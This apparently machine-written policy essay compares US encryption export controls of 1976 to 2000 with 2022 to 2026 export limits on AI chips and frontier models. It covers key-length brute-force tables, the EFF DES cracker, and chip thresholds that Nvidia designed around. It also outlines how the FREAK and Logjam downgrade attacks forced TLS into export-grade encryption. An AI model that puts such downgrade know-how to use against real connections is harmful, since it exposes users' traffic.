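# What the encryption policy fights predict for AI regulation justified by national security

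## What the encryption disputes were about and how a technology becomes a security matter

Encryption uses mathematics to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States government treated strong encryption as a national security matter. It required export licences, tried to build government access into products, and then gave up most of both policies. Officials now apply similar arguments and some of the same legal tools to artificial intelligence (AI). Does the history of encryption policy show what will follow if the government regulates AI as a security matter?

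In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops and breaks codes for the US government, was weighing rules for companies that use AI to study cryptography, according to Reuters reporting in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Staff would need security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading US AI developers, had already paused such research at the agency's request. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the controls of the 1990s, which failed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the new rules to fail too, because foreign companies would do the research themselves.

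In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on government control of AI, Leicht doubts that the encryption precedent applies. He counts encryption among the few technologies that modern states tried and failed to control, and thinks AI is much easier to control because it depends on centralised infrastructure, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. Whether Soghoian or Leicht is closer to the truth depends on what failed in the 1990s and why.

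### Keys and key length

An encryption program takes a readable message and a key, which is a string of ones and zeros, and produces text that looks random. Anyone with the right key can reverse the process. In a well-designed system the method can be public, because secrecy depends only on the key.

An attacker who finds no flaw in the encryption method has to try keys one after another. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a machine testing a billion keys a second can try in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need a little over two years for a 56-bit key and roughly 10²² years for a 128-bit key. This is why so much of the encryption dispute was about key length. An agency with very large computers can tolerate products with short keys because it can search them, but a long key shuts it out along with everyone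 else.

Before the 1970s, both parties to a message needed the same key, so they had to share it secretly first. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, removed that need. In its most familiar form, each user has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. This lets two strangers, such as an online shop and its customer, communicate securely over an open network.

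Public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, and a good enough shortcut for solving them makes key length much less important. The present worry is that such shortcuts exist. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government.

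### The NSA's two missions and the FBI's wiretaps

The NSA is responsible for both reading foreign communications and protecting American ones. NSA's *Research Overview* gives both as reasons for the agency's work in mathematics, and Defense One (2026) describes one NSA directorate as handling both intelligence collection and cyberdefence. Americans and foreigners use the same products and ciphers, so a decision that helps with one job often hurts the other. If the agency's mathematicians find a flaw in a popular cipher, they can keep quiet and go on reading foreign traffic, or they can get the flaw repaired and lose that access.

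The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the first public US encryption standard, illustrates both jobs. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, based it on an IBM design, and the NSA recommended changes. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56, which clearly weakened the cipher. Other changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that few outsiders knew at the time. Critics suspected a hidden trapdoor. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. The result suited the NSA, which wanted American banks to be safe from ordinary attackers but did not want a cipher that its own computers couldn't break.

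Outsiders can seldom tell which job is driving a decision. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's remark about the agency from the Reuters story: "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield." The events of December 2026 fit the remark. The NSA urged a quick move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards whose mathematics does not share the weaknesses, which is plainly defensive advice. But seeing new code-breaking results first would help the agency with either job.

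The FBI's interest was domestic. Its agents could tap a telephone line with a court order, but they would hear only noise if the call was encrypted. In *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of the encryption rules, Foley (2019) found no sign of police concerns in the hearings and public debates of the early 1980s, when most users of encryption were businesses. Those concerns emerged in the 1990s, with personal computers and new telecommunications products. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, backed by a large company's marketing. The government responded with the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys investigators could obtain. The National Research Council describes the plan as partly an effort to keep such telephones from defeating authorised wiretaps.

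The agencies' different targets shaped the policies. Export limits addressed the NSA's problem, because its targets were abroad. These limits did little directly for the FBI, whose suspects could buy their telephones at home, so the FBI needed influence over what companies sold to Americans.

### From 1976 to January 2000

Diffie and Hellman published their idea in 1976, and DES became a federal standard the next year. NSA leaders tried to restrain academic research, found they had little legal authority to do so, and settled for a voluntary review of papers before publication, which began in 1980. For the rest of the 1980s, academics were mostly content, while companies complained that export rules kept them from selling strong products overseas. The White House announced Clipper in April 1993 and met fierce opposition; Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* dates the programme's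 end to 1996. That year President Clinton also signed an order that took commercial encryption off the munitions list, and Commerce Department rules of January 2000 lifted most of the remaining limits on commercial products. The FBI resumed its side of the argument in the 2010s, this time over encrypted smartphones.

### How export licensing works

An export control requires a government licence before items, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. The government publishes a list of what it controls. A company checks whether its product is on the list and whether the destination, buyer or intended use means it needs a licence. If so, it applies, and officials approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Companies that skip the process face penalties.

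Two export control lists covered encryption. The State Department ran the Munitions List, for goods "inherently military in character", and the Commerce Department ran a list that now covers mainly goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that most products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List unless the State Department agreed to transfer them to Commerce. The NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, had a strong advisory role at both departments, so an American software company that wanted to sell a stronger product in Germany in effect needed the agency's approval.

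Export law gives officials unusual freedom. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide what needed a licence, and it largely exempted those decisions from public comment and court review. Congress pushed back a little in 1969 by recommending that officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from a country outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that now controls goods with both civilian and military uses, can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Export law is therefore the easiest tool for officials to use when they suddenly become worried about a new technology, even if the worry has little to do with exports.

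These rules also apply inside the United States. Under the doctrine of deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. Officials applied the same reasoning to cryptography when they restricted technical talks at open scientific meetings in the United States because foreigners might be listening. The doctrine can also limit who may work with a model inside an AI company, since these companies employ many researchers from abroad. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.

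### What there is to control in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs are good. A thief would want to steal the weights, because anyone who has them and enough compute, meaning processing power, can run the model. According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, the ingredients of a frontier model are engineering talent, energy and semiconductor chips, and the United States began treating advanced AI chips as a security issue in 2018.

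Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A government that wants to restrict AI can therefore target chips, weights, or access to hosted models. Chips are physical goods that have to cross a border. Weights are a file, which people can copy as easily as an encryption program. Access to a hosted model is a service that the company can switch off.

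### How an issue becomes a security issue

Most technologies with military uses never provoke a fight like the one over encryption. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a general account of how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they called securitization. As Baele and Thomson describe it in *Securitization Theory*, a speaker declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and an audience accepts both the claim and exceptional measures that it would not otherwise tolerate.

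The idea came from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" is itself an act, and Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* argues that saying "security" works in a similar way. An official who uses the word claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block a development. Wæver warned that people in power can always try this to gain control of an issue. If the audience rejects the claim, the official has made only a securitizing move, as E-IR's textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, explains. An issue can also return to ordinary political bargaining, which the three theorists generally preferred.

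Encryption fits the scheme fairly well. The speakers were NSA leaders and later the FBI, and the threatened object was the government's ability to read foreign messages and tap telephones at home. The exceptional measure was treating commercial software as a munition. The audience's response was mixed. Congress and the courts left the export rules in place for two decades, but nearly all the written comments on the Clipper standard opposed it. The scheme's emphasis on dramatic speech fits less well, because much of the control came from licensing officers applying an old statute without a major speech to announce it. Later scholars have widened the theory to include such routines.

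More groups present AI as a security threat than did so with encryption. Officials warn about China, while companies and researchers warn about catastrophe. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential and systemic risk as itself a securitizing move. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts the American export controls on chips as a successful one, which rivalry with China made easy to accept. By mid-2026, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had turned from promoting AI to restricting frontier models on national-security grounds, through a "voluntary" pre-release review backed by the threat of export controls.

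Part of the industry accepts the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide how code-breaking research proceeds and who sees the results. Leicht suspects that developers accept it partly because their own products alarm them and partly because they fear what officials would do if they refused. Acceptance does not always lead to tighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that security framing, which presents AI chiefly as a threat to or an asset of national security, makes the case against regulation almost irresistible, because any rule starts to look like a risk to national survival.

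Some threats are real, and saying that officials "securitized" an issue does not have to mean that they made it up. The term can easily sound that way, though, and it then becomes a way to avoid the evidence. Scholars who use the theory to study the Islamic State do not deny that the group carried out attacks, and Baele and Thomson report arguments that a genuine emergency may call for securitization. Leicht, writing about AI, says the word is "not just a pejorative" when a technology carries actual security risks. A Lawfare contributor who regards the chip controls as a cautionary tale still grants that if safeguards failed on a model with strong hacking abilities, it could give a hostile actor real advantages over fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

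It seems best to judge the threat separately from the remedy. Encryption really could defeat a wiretap, but it does not follow that Clipper would have kept many wiretaps working.

### Safety advocates and security hawks

The 1998 book accepted that lobbyists and pressure groups can be speakers too. In AI, some of them are safety advocates, whose main aim is to prevent harm from the technology, whoever uses it. They worry about accidents, misuse and loss of control in American laboratories as much as in Chinese ones. Security hawks are the officials, legislators and analysts whose priority is denying capabilities to rival states or criminals, and China hawks are those among them who concentrate on China. A safety advocate and a China hawk can support the same limit on chip exports. They are likely to disagree about a very powerful model in American hands, because the safety advocate may want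 to slow work on it and the China hawk may want to extend the American lead.

The response to HIV/AIDS suggests a risk in such alliances. According to Baele and Thomson's summary of his work, Stefan Elbe found that treating the epidemic as a security threat could raise awareness and unlock resources, but that it also moved the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations. Leicht fears something similar for AI, where outside experts might arrive at the White House to discuss the risks of a new model and find everyone in the Situation Room.

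## Encryption export limits and the weaker products they produced

### From the munitions list to a licence

Encryption went onto the munitions list after the Second World War, when governments and their armed forces were almost its only buyers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) compares it with nuclear energy, which was also almost entirely military at the time. (Both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.) Officials listed all cryptography, regardless of its function or intended user, and it stayed on the list long after banks and computer companies had come to need it. Officials tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength, but this did not work well because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

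The statute behind the arms list gives the executive about as much discretion as general export law does. The U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* (2012) bars judicial review of the President's choice of items. Unless it brought a constitutional challenge, a company could not ask a judge to rule that its email program was wrongly listed as a weapon.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how a maker got approval to export an encryption product. The maker first had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, even if it never meant to export. Then it talked to the NSA about what the product did and what would have to change. After that it could ask the State Department to move the product to the Commerce Department's list, where one review normally covered all later sales. Otherwise it applied for a munitions licence, naming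 the product, the foreign customer and the intended use. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) explains that the State Department ordinarily referred these applications to the Defense Department and the NSA before approving or refusing them.

Besides key length, the NSA considered how the maker had built the cipher into the product and whether a user could swap in a stronger one. The NSA and the State Department also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where customers could plug in their own, although the regulations did not mention such products. One large vendor told the National Research Council that it was reluctant to build software in separate modules because it feared that an internal connection between them might lead to the rejection of an export application.

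A company that was refused an export license could do little to challenge it. The reasons were sometimes classified, so officials could not lawfully share them with an applicant who had no security clearance. No independent body heard appeals. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest. For items on the Commerce list, by contrast, officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse and faced court review.

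The approval figures were also largely inconclusive. Officials said they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they had held products back after hearing informally that they would be refused, and those cases were not counted. Officials also reported making decisions within days or a few weeks, but they counted from the formal filing, after negotiations over the design had finished. Some companies would speak to the Council only in confidence because they thought criticism might hurt their next application.

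Outsiders could not always tell which agency had refused an export. In one case, a US bank wanted to use encryption at a branch in China, and the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record. A Swiss firm got the contract. According to the Council, the NSA took the blame for some refusals it had no part in.

### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster export approval for products with weak encryption. A mass-market program would move to the Commerce list automatically if it used one of two RSA ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key and met some further conditions. Users had to be unable to alter the encryption, and the program had to pass a "vector test", in which the State Department sent the vendor data and a random key, the vendor encrypted the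 data, and officials checked the result.

The arrangement also included a limit that mattered a great deal two decades later. Programs often use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key before the main encryption begins, and the arrangement capped the numbers in that step at 512 bits. That is much weaker than it sounds, because public-key systems need far longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same protection.

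The State Department published the conditions in a newsletter, not in the Federal Register, and could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought it had most likely come from political compromises. A fixed limit also becomes outdated as computers get faster, a problem that returned with the performance thresholds for AI chips.

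Neither side can have been very happy with the deal. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, and a company's product plans and personnel files need to stay secret for longer than that. Yet even weak encryption was a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. If few people encrypt, the equipment can treat encryption as a sign that a message is interesting and save it for later, but once many people do, the disks fill up with messages that nobody has had time to judge.

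Products intended only for banking or money transactions could be exported with keys of any length, because the security agencies accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. The government also usually granted American-controlled companies licences for stronger encryption for internal use. These exceptions suggest that officials knew 40-bit keys were too weak to protect anything valuable.

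### Weak encryption at home

No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy or use inside the United States, but many got the weaker export version because companies had commercial reasons to sell only one. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a longer key cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions for years cost much more. Selling a stronger version at home also showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Few American buyers cared enough about security to make a second version worthwhile.

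Some large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Lotus, made separate foreign versions of their products with weaker "export-grade" encryption or none (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Netscape sold a boxed version of its early web browser in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys, but limited the free download to 40-bit keys because people abroad could get it too. Downloading was easier than going to a shop, so the weaker version became the more common one in the United States as well. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

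The limits also affected features that officials did not want to restrict. Kerberos is a program that checks users' identities, and the rules exempted that purpose. But it could also encrypt messages, and both functions used the same code. Most sites that distributed Kerberos therefore removed all the cryptographic parts, which made it less useful for checking identities.

The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls had probably slowed the spread of encryption products in the United States and reduced the number sold. A policy aimed at the NSA's foreign targets therefore gave the FBI some indirect help with its domestic ones. Diffie and Landau go further and say that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their domestic effect as for their foreign one. The FBI's statement is good evidence of the domestic effect but not of the government's motive.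 The Council's own account is more useful on motive. After talks with senior officials, it listed influence over the commercial development of cryptography as one of the two main purposes of the controls.

### How long the keys lasted

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, entered a code-breaking contest with a machine it had built to attack DES. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives an average speed of 88.8 billion keys a second, rising to 92.6 billion at the end, so 90 billion is a fair round figure. Dividing the number of possible keys by that rate gives the time needed to try them all.

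| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An attacker finds the key halfway through the search on average, so the typical time is half the figure shown. For 128 bits this makes no practical difference, because the full search would take nearly nine billion times the age of the universe.

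Researchers and hobbyists had been publicly breaking shorter keys since 1995. That summer Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered an order form that a Netscape browser had sent with 40-bit encryption. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005) credits David Byers in Sweden and Eric Young in the UK with an independent break in the same month. In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, an MIT undergraduate, broke 40-bit encryption in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

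RSA Data Security, which wanted to sell stronger products, then offered a series of challenges at different key lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit one in January 1997 in just under three and a half hours. He said in his announcement, quoted in Stewart (1997), that he used about 250 idle machines and tested 100 billion keys an hour. Neumann (1997) reports in *48-bit RC5 code broken* that Germano Caronni, a graduate student in Switzerland, solved the 48-bit challenge with 3,500 computers in 312 hours.

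DES, with its 56-bit key, took longer to break. A volunteer effort called DESCHALL won the first contest in June 1997 after searching for about five months on thousands of ordinary computers connected over the internet. Another network of volunteers cut the time to 39 days in early 1998. EFF's machine then took 56 hours, which was partly luck, because it found the key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities. The machine was an ordinary personal computer attached to about 1,500 custom chips, and fewer than ten people built it, none of them full time. EFF budgeted $210,000 for the project, with $80,000 for design and testing and the rest for materials. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

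Officials had taken the earlier code-breaking contests as evidence that encryption was hard to break. At a House hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell said. In early 1998, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that breaking a 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers four months, and that the FBI obviously had no such resources.

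Crowell may have been right about the Cray, but it was a general-purpose machine, and nobody who wanted to break codes cheaply would have bought one. EFF's chips only tested keys, and a machine built from them, costing less than a tenth as much as the Cray, would have taken six and a half years to do a full 64-bit search. Specialists already knew the idea, because the Canadian cryptographer Michael Wiener had published plans for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993, but EFF built one. Diffie pointed out in EFF's press release that criminals and spies could use such a machine on real messages, whereas they could not use a huge internet collaboration because it cannot be kept secret.

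### What the government may have gained

Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign communications as encryption spread, and they wanted to delay that loss. This aim was more modest than the government's critics sometimes allowed, and it helps explain a limit that may seem pointless if a student could break a 40-bit key in an afternoon.

The National Research Council thought the export controls had succeeded to some extent. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. When the Commerce Department and the NSA looked for foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, they found none. Separate foreign encryption programs were easy to find, but they were less convenient, and some were badly designed. The Council read the manuals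 of several and found that one British product accepted a single character as a key. People who cared a lot about secrecy could still get it. The controls mainly affected people who would have encrypted their messages only if their word processor or browser did it for them, and intelligence agencies can learn a lot from those people's messages.

The NSA's most important targets were probably out of reach, because major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. Any intelligence access the NSA preserved came mostly from smaller governments, companies and groups without the skill to build their own systems.

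Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. That could mean the controls were working, or that few people were interested in encryption. Americans could legally buy any encryption they wanted, and they did not use it much either. The Council attributed the low use to some mixture of the two causes. Comparing foreigners with Americans cannot separate them, because the controls had weakened the products sold in America too.

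To measure the intelligence benefit of the export limits, an outsider would need to know which messages the NSA read, what the government did differently as a result, and which senders would have used strong encryption if American companies had been free to supply it. The NSA can know which messages it read and perhaps some of what the government did as a result, but it keeps both secret. Even the NSA can only guess which senders would have used strong encryption. Licensing had a more visible benefit, because it required companies to show officials how their products worked, sometimes including the source code. Foreign companies had no reason to do the same.

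### FREAK and Logjam

The rules of January 2000 allowed companies to export strong encryption but did not require anyone to remove the weak kind. Modern software still supported weak encryption in 2015, when researchers found two ways to make the software use it.

Both attacks worked on TLS, the successor to Netscape's original design and the system that protects most web connections. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the designers included export-grade methods, which used 512-bit public-key numbers, so that American servers could communicate with the browsers foreigners were allowed to have. By 2015 modern browsers no longer requested these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

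To use FREAK, an attack that researchers disclosed in March 2015, an attacker had to intercept traffic between the browser and the server, for example on a public wireless network. The attacker changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit key signed with its long-term key. A correctly written browser would have refused a short key it had not requested, but bugs in widely used software, including Apple's, made browsers accept it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on rented computers for about $100. Because many servers used the same short key until someone restarted them, one break could open many connections. The NSA's own website was vulnerable, and a University of Michigan scan of the internet found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept the export-grade request.

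Logjam, which followed in May, exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a programming bug. It attacked Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. The server signed the numbers it sent for the exchange but not the name of the method it was using, so an attacker could request the export-grade version and pass off the reply as the ordinary one. Adrian and colleagues, who described the attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on a large prime number the server uses, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about a minute.

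These percentages measure vulnerable servers, not actual attacks. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old methods. But TLS included the export-grade methods only because of the licensing rules, and anyone in the right place on a network could use them against Americans as well as foreigners.

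## Export limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The limits on AI chips work much like the key-length limits of the 1990s. Officials pick a measurable property, set a threshold and require a licence for products above it. Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months, so a country that cannot get the chips should find it hard to build the model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a two-part strategy in which the controls restrict China's supply of compute while industrial policy and partnerships abroad expand America's.

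### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The first limits came by private letter in August 2022, when officials told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its two most powerful chips in China. BIS issued a general rule on 7 October.

A chip needed a licence under that rule if it reached two thresholds at once. BIS set the first at a score of 4,800. The score, which the rules now call total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second for the links that carry data between chips, which matter because no single chip can train a large model. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes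 a second.

Within weeks Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links on the A100's successor, the H100, to make the H800. Both chips calculated as fast as the originals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test for links between chips. It also added a measure of speed per square millimetre of silicon, to stop makers evading the limit by selling a powerful chip as several small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below the score of 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls started for most chips.

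| Nvidia chip | Speed score | Links (GB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 limits, licence needed from 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 limits, licence needed from 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits, licence needed from April 2025 |
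| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The scores follow from Nvidia's published specifications, but they leave out memory, which was the H20's strength. Although the H20 was a poor chip for training models, it was a good one for running them, because its memory was faster than the H100's. A chip answering users' questions often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating.

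Officials and companies disagreed about whether designing a product to fall just within an export limit was compliance or evasion. In 1992 the NSA had agreed to the 40-bit limit on encryption keys with the industry, and it wanted companies to make products with 40-bit keys. In 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took the opposite view of chips. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would put export controls on that chip the very next day.

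### Country caps

If export rules limit only the speed of each chip, a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits by country on the number of chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

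The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained barred from buying. Roughly 120 countries in between, among them India, Singapore and Switzerland, each got an allowance through 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the allowance.

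Nvidia, other American companies and many middle-tier governments objected to the rule. Harithas (2025) thought the middle-tier countries might jointly pursue a "Third Way" instead of choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text, including an entry for model weights, remained in the regulations until its repeal eighteen months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing confusion during that time about which parts still applied.

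### Permission to sell the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia again and required a licence for the H20. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging their companies from buying the chip.

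President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200's speed score is nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. It requires that shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed half of what the maker ships to American users, that exports not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer screen for unauthorised remote users.

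This sequence is hard to reconcile with a consistent security judgement. Officials stopped a weak chip in April and approved a much stronger one in December. The best defence is that the limit should move with the technology, and by then Nvidia had released a newer generation, Blackwell, which stayed off limits. But the revenue shares suggest that officials were also treating the licences as something to sell.

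### Megaspeed and the missing count

Chinese companies could get chips without waiting for licences. Smugglers sold them servers, and nominally Singaporean or Malaysian companies could buy chips that Chinese buyers could not. Chinese developers could also rent chips in foreign data centres, which was mostly legal. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) described the rental gap seven months after the first rule. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes how the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

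The US government may have deliberately left the rental gap open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that rentals let officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and left officials able to threaten a cutoff later.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire's December 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out the history, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed moved to a newly formed Singapore company, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.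 It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers did not need a licence to sell it the chips.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In mid-November 2026, it and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a public statement on the case, which is unusual while a case is open. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes the statement. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site. The Justice Department then took over and now leads a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

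Accounts differ on why Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to that request. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) cites reports that the pause came after Nvidia's general counsel visited BIS, and that a proposal to blacklist Megaspeed then stalled for months. Commerce officials say that no senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

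On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Officials will by default deny licences to sell them American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion. The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia's own ban. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers in the meantime.

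A company can evade a blacklist of names by setting up a new company, which is cheap to do. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies automatically, but suspended it that November during a trade truce with China. Two weeks before the Megaspeed listing, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

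The criminal cases are better evidence of smuggling in general than the Megaspeed affair. The joint statement cites six investigations under the Trump administration, in which 17 defendants are accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These are accusations, and cover only what investigators found. Nobody has published a reliable count of the restricted chips in China.

### The remote-access rule of 16 November

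A week before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued its largest chip rule in almost two years. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

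The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

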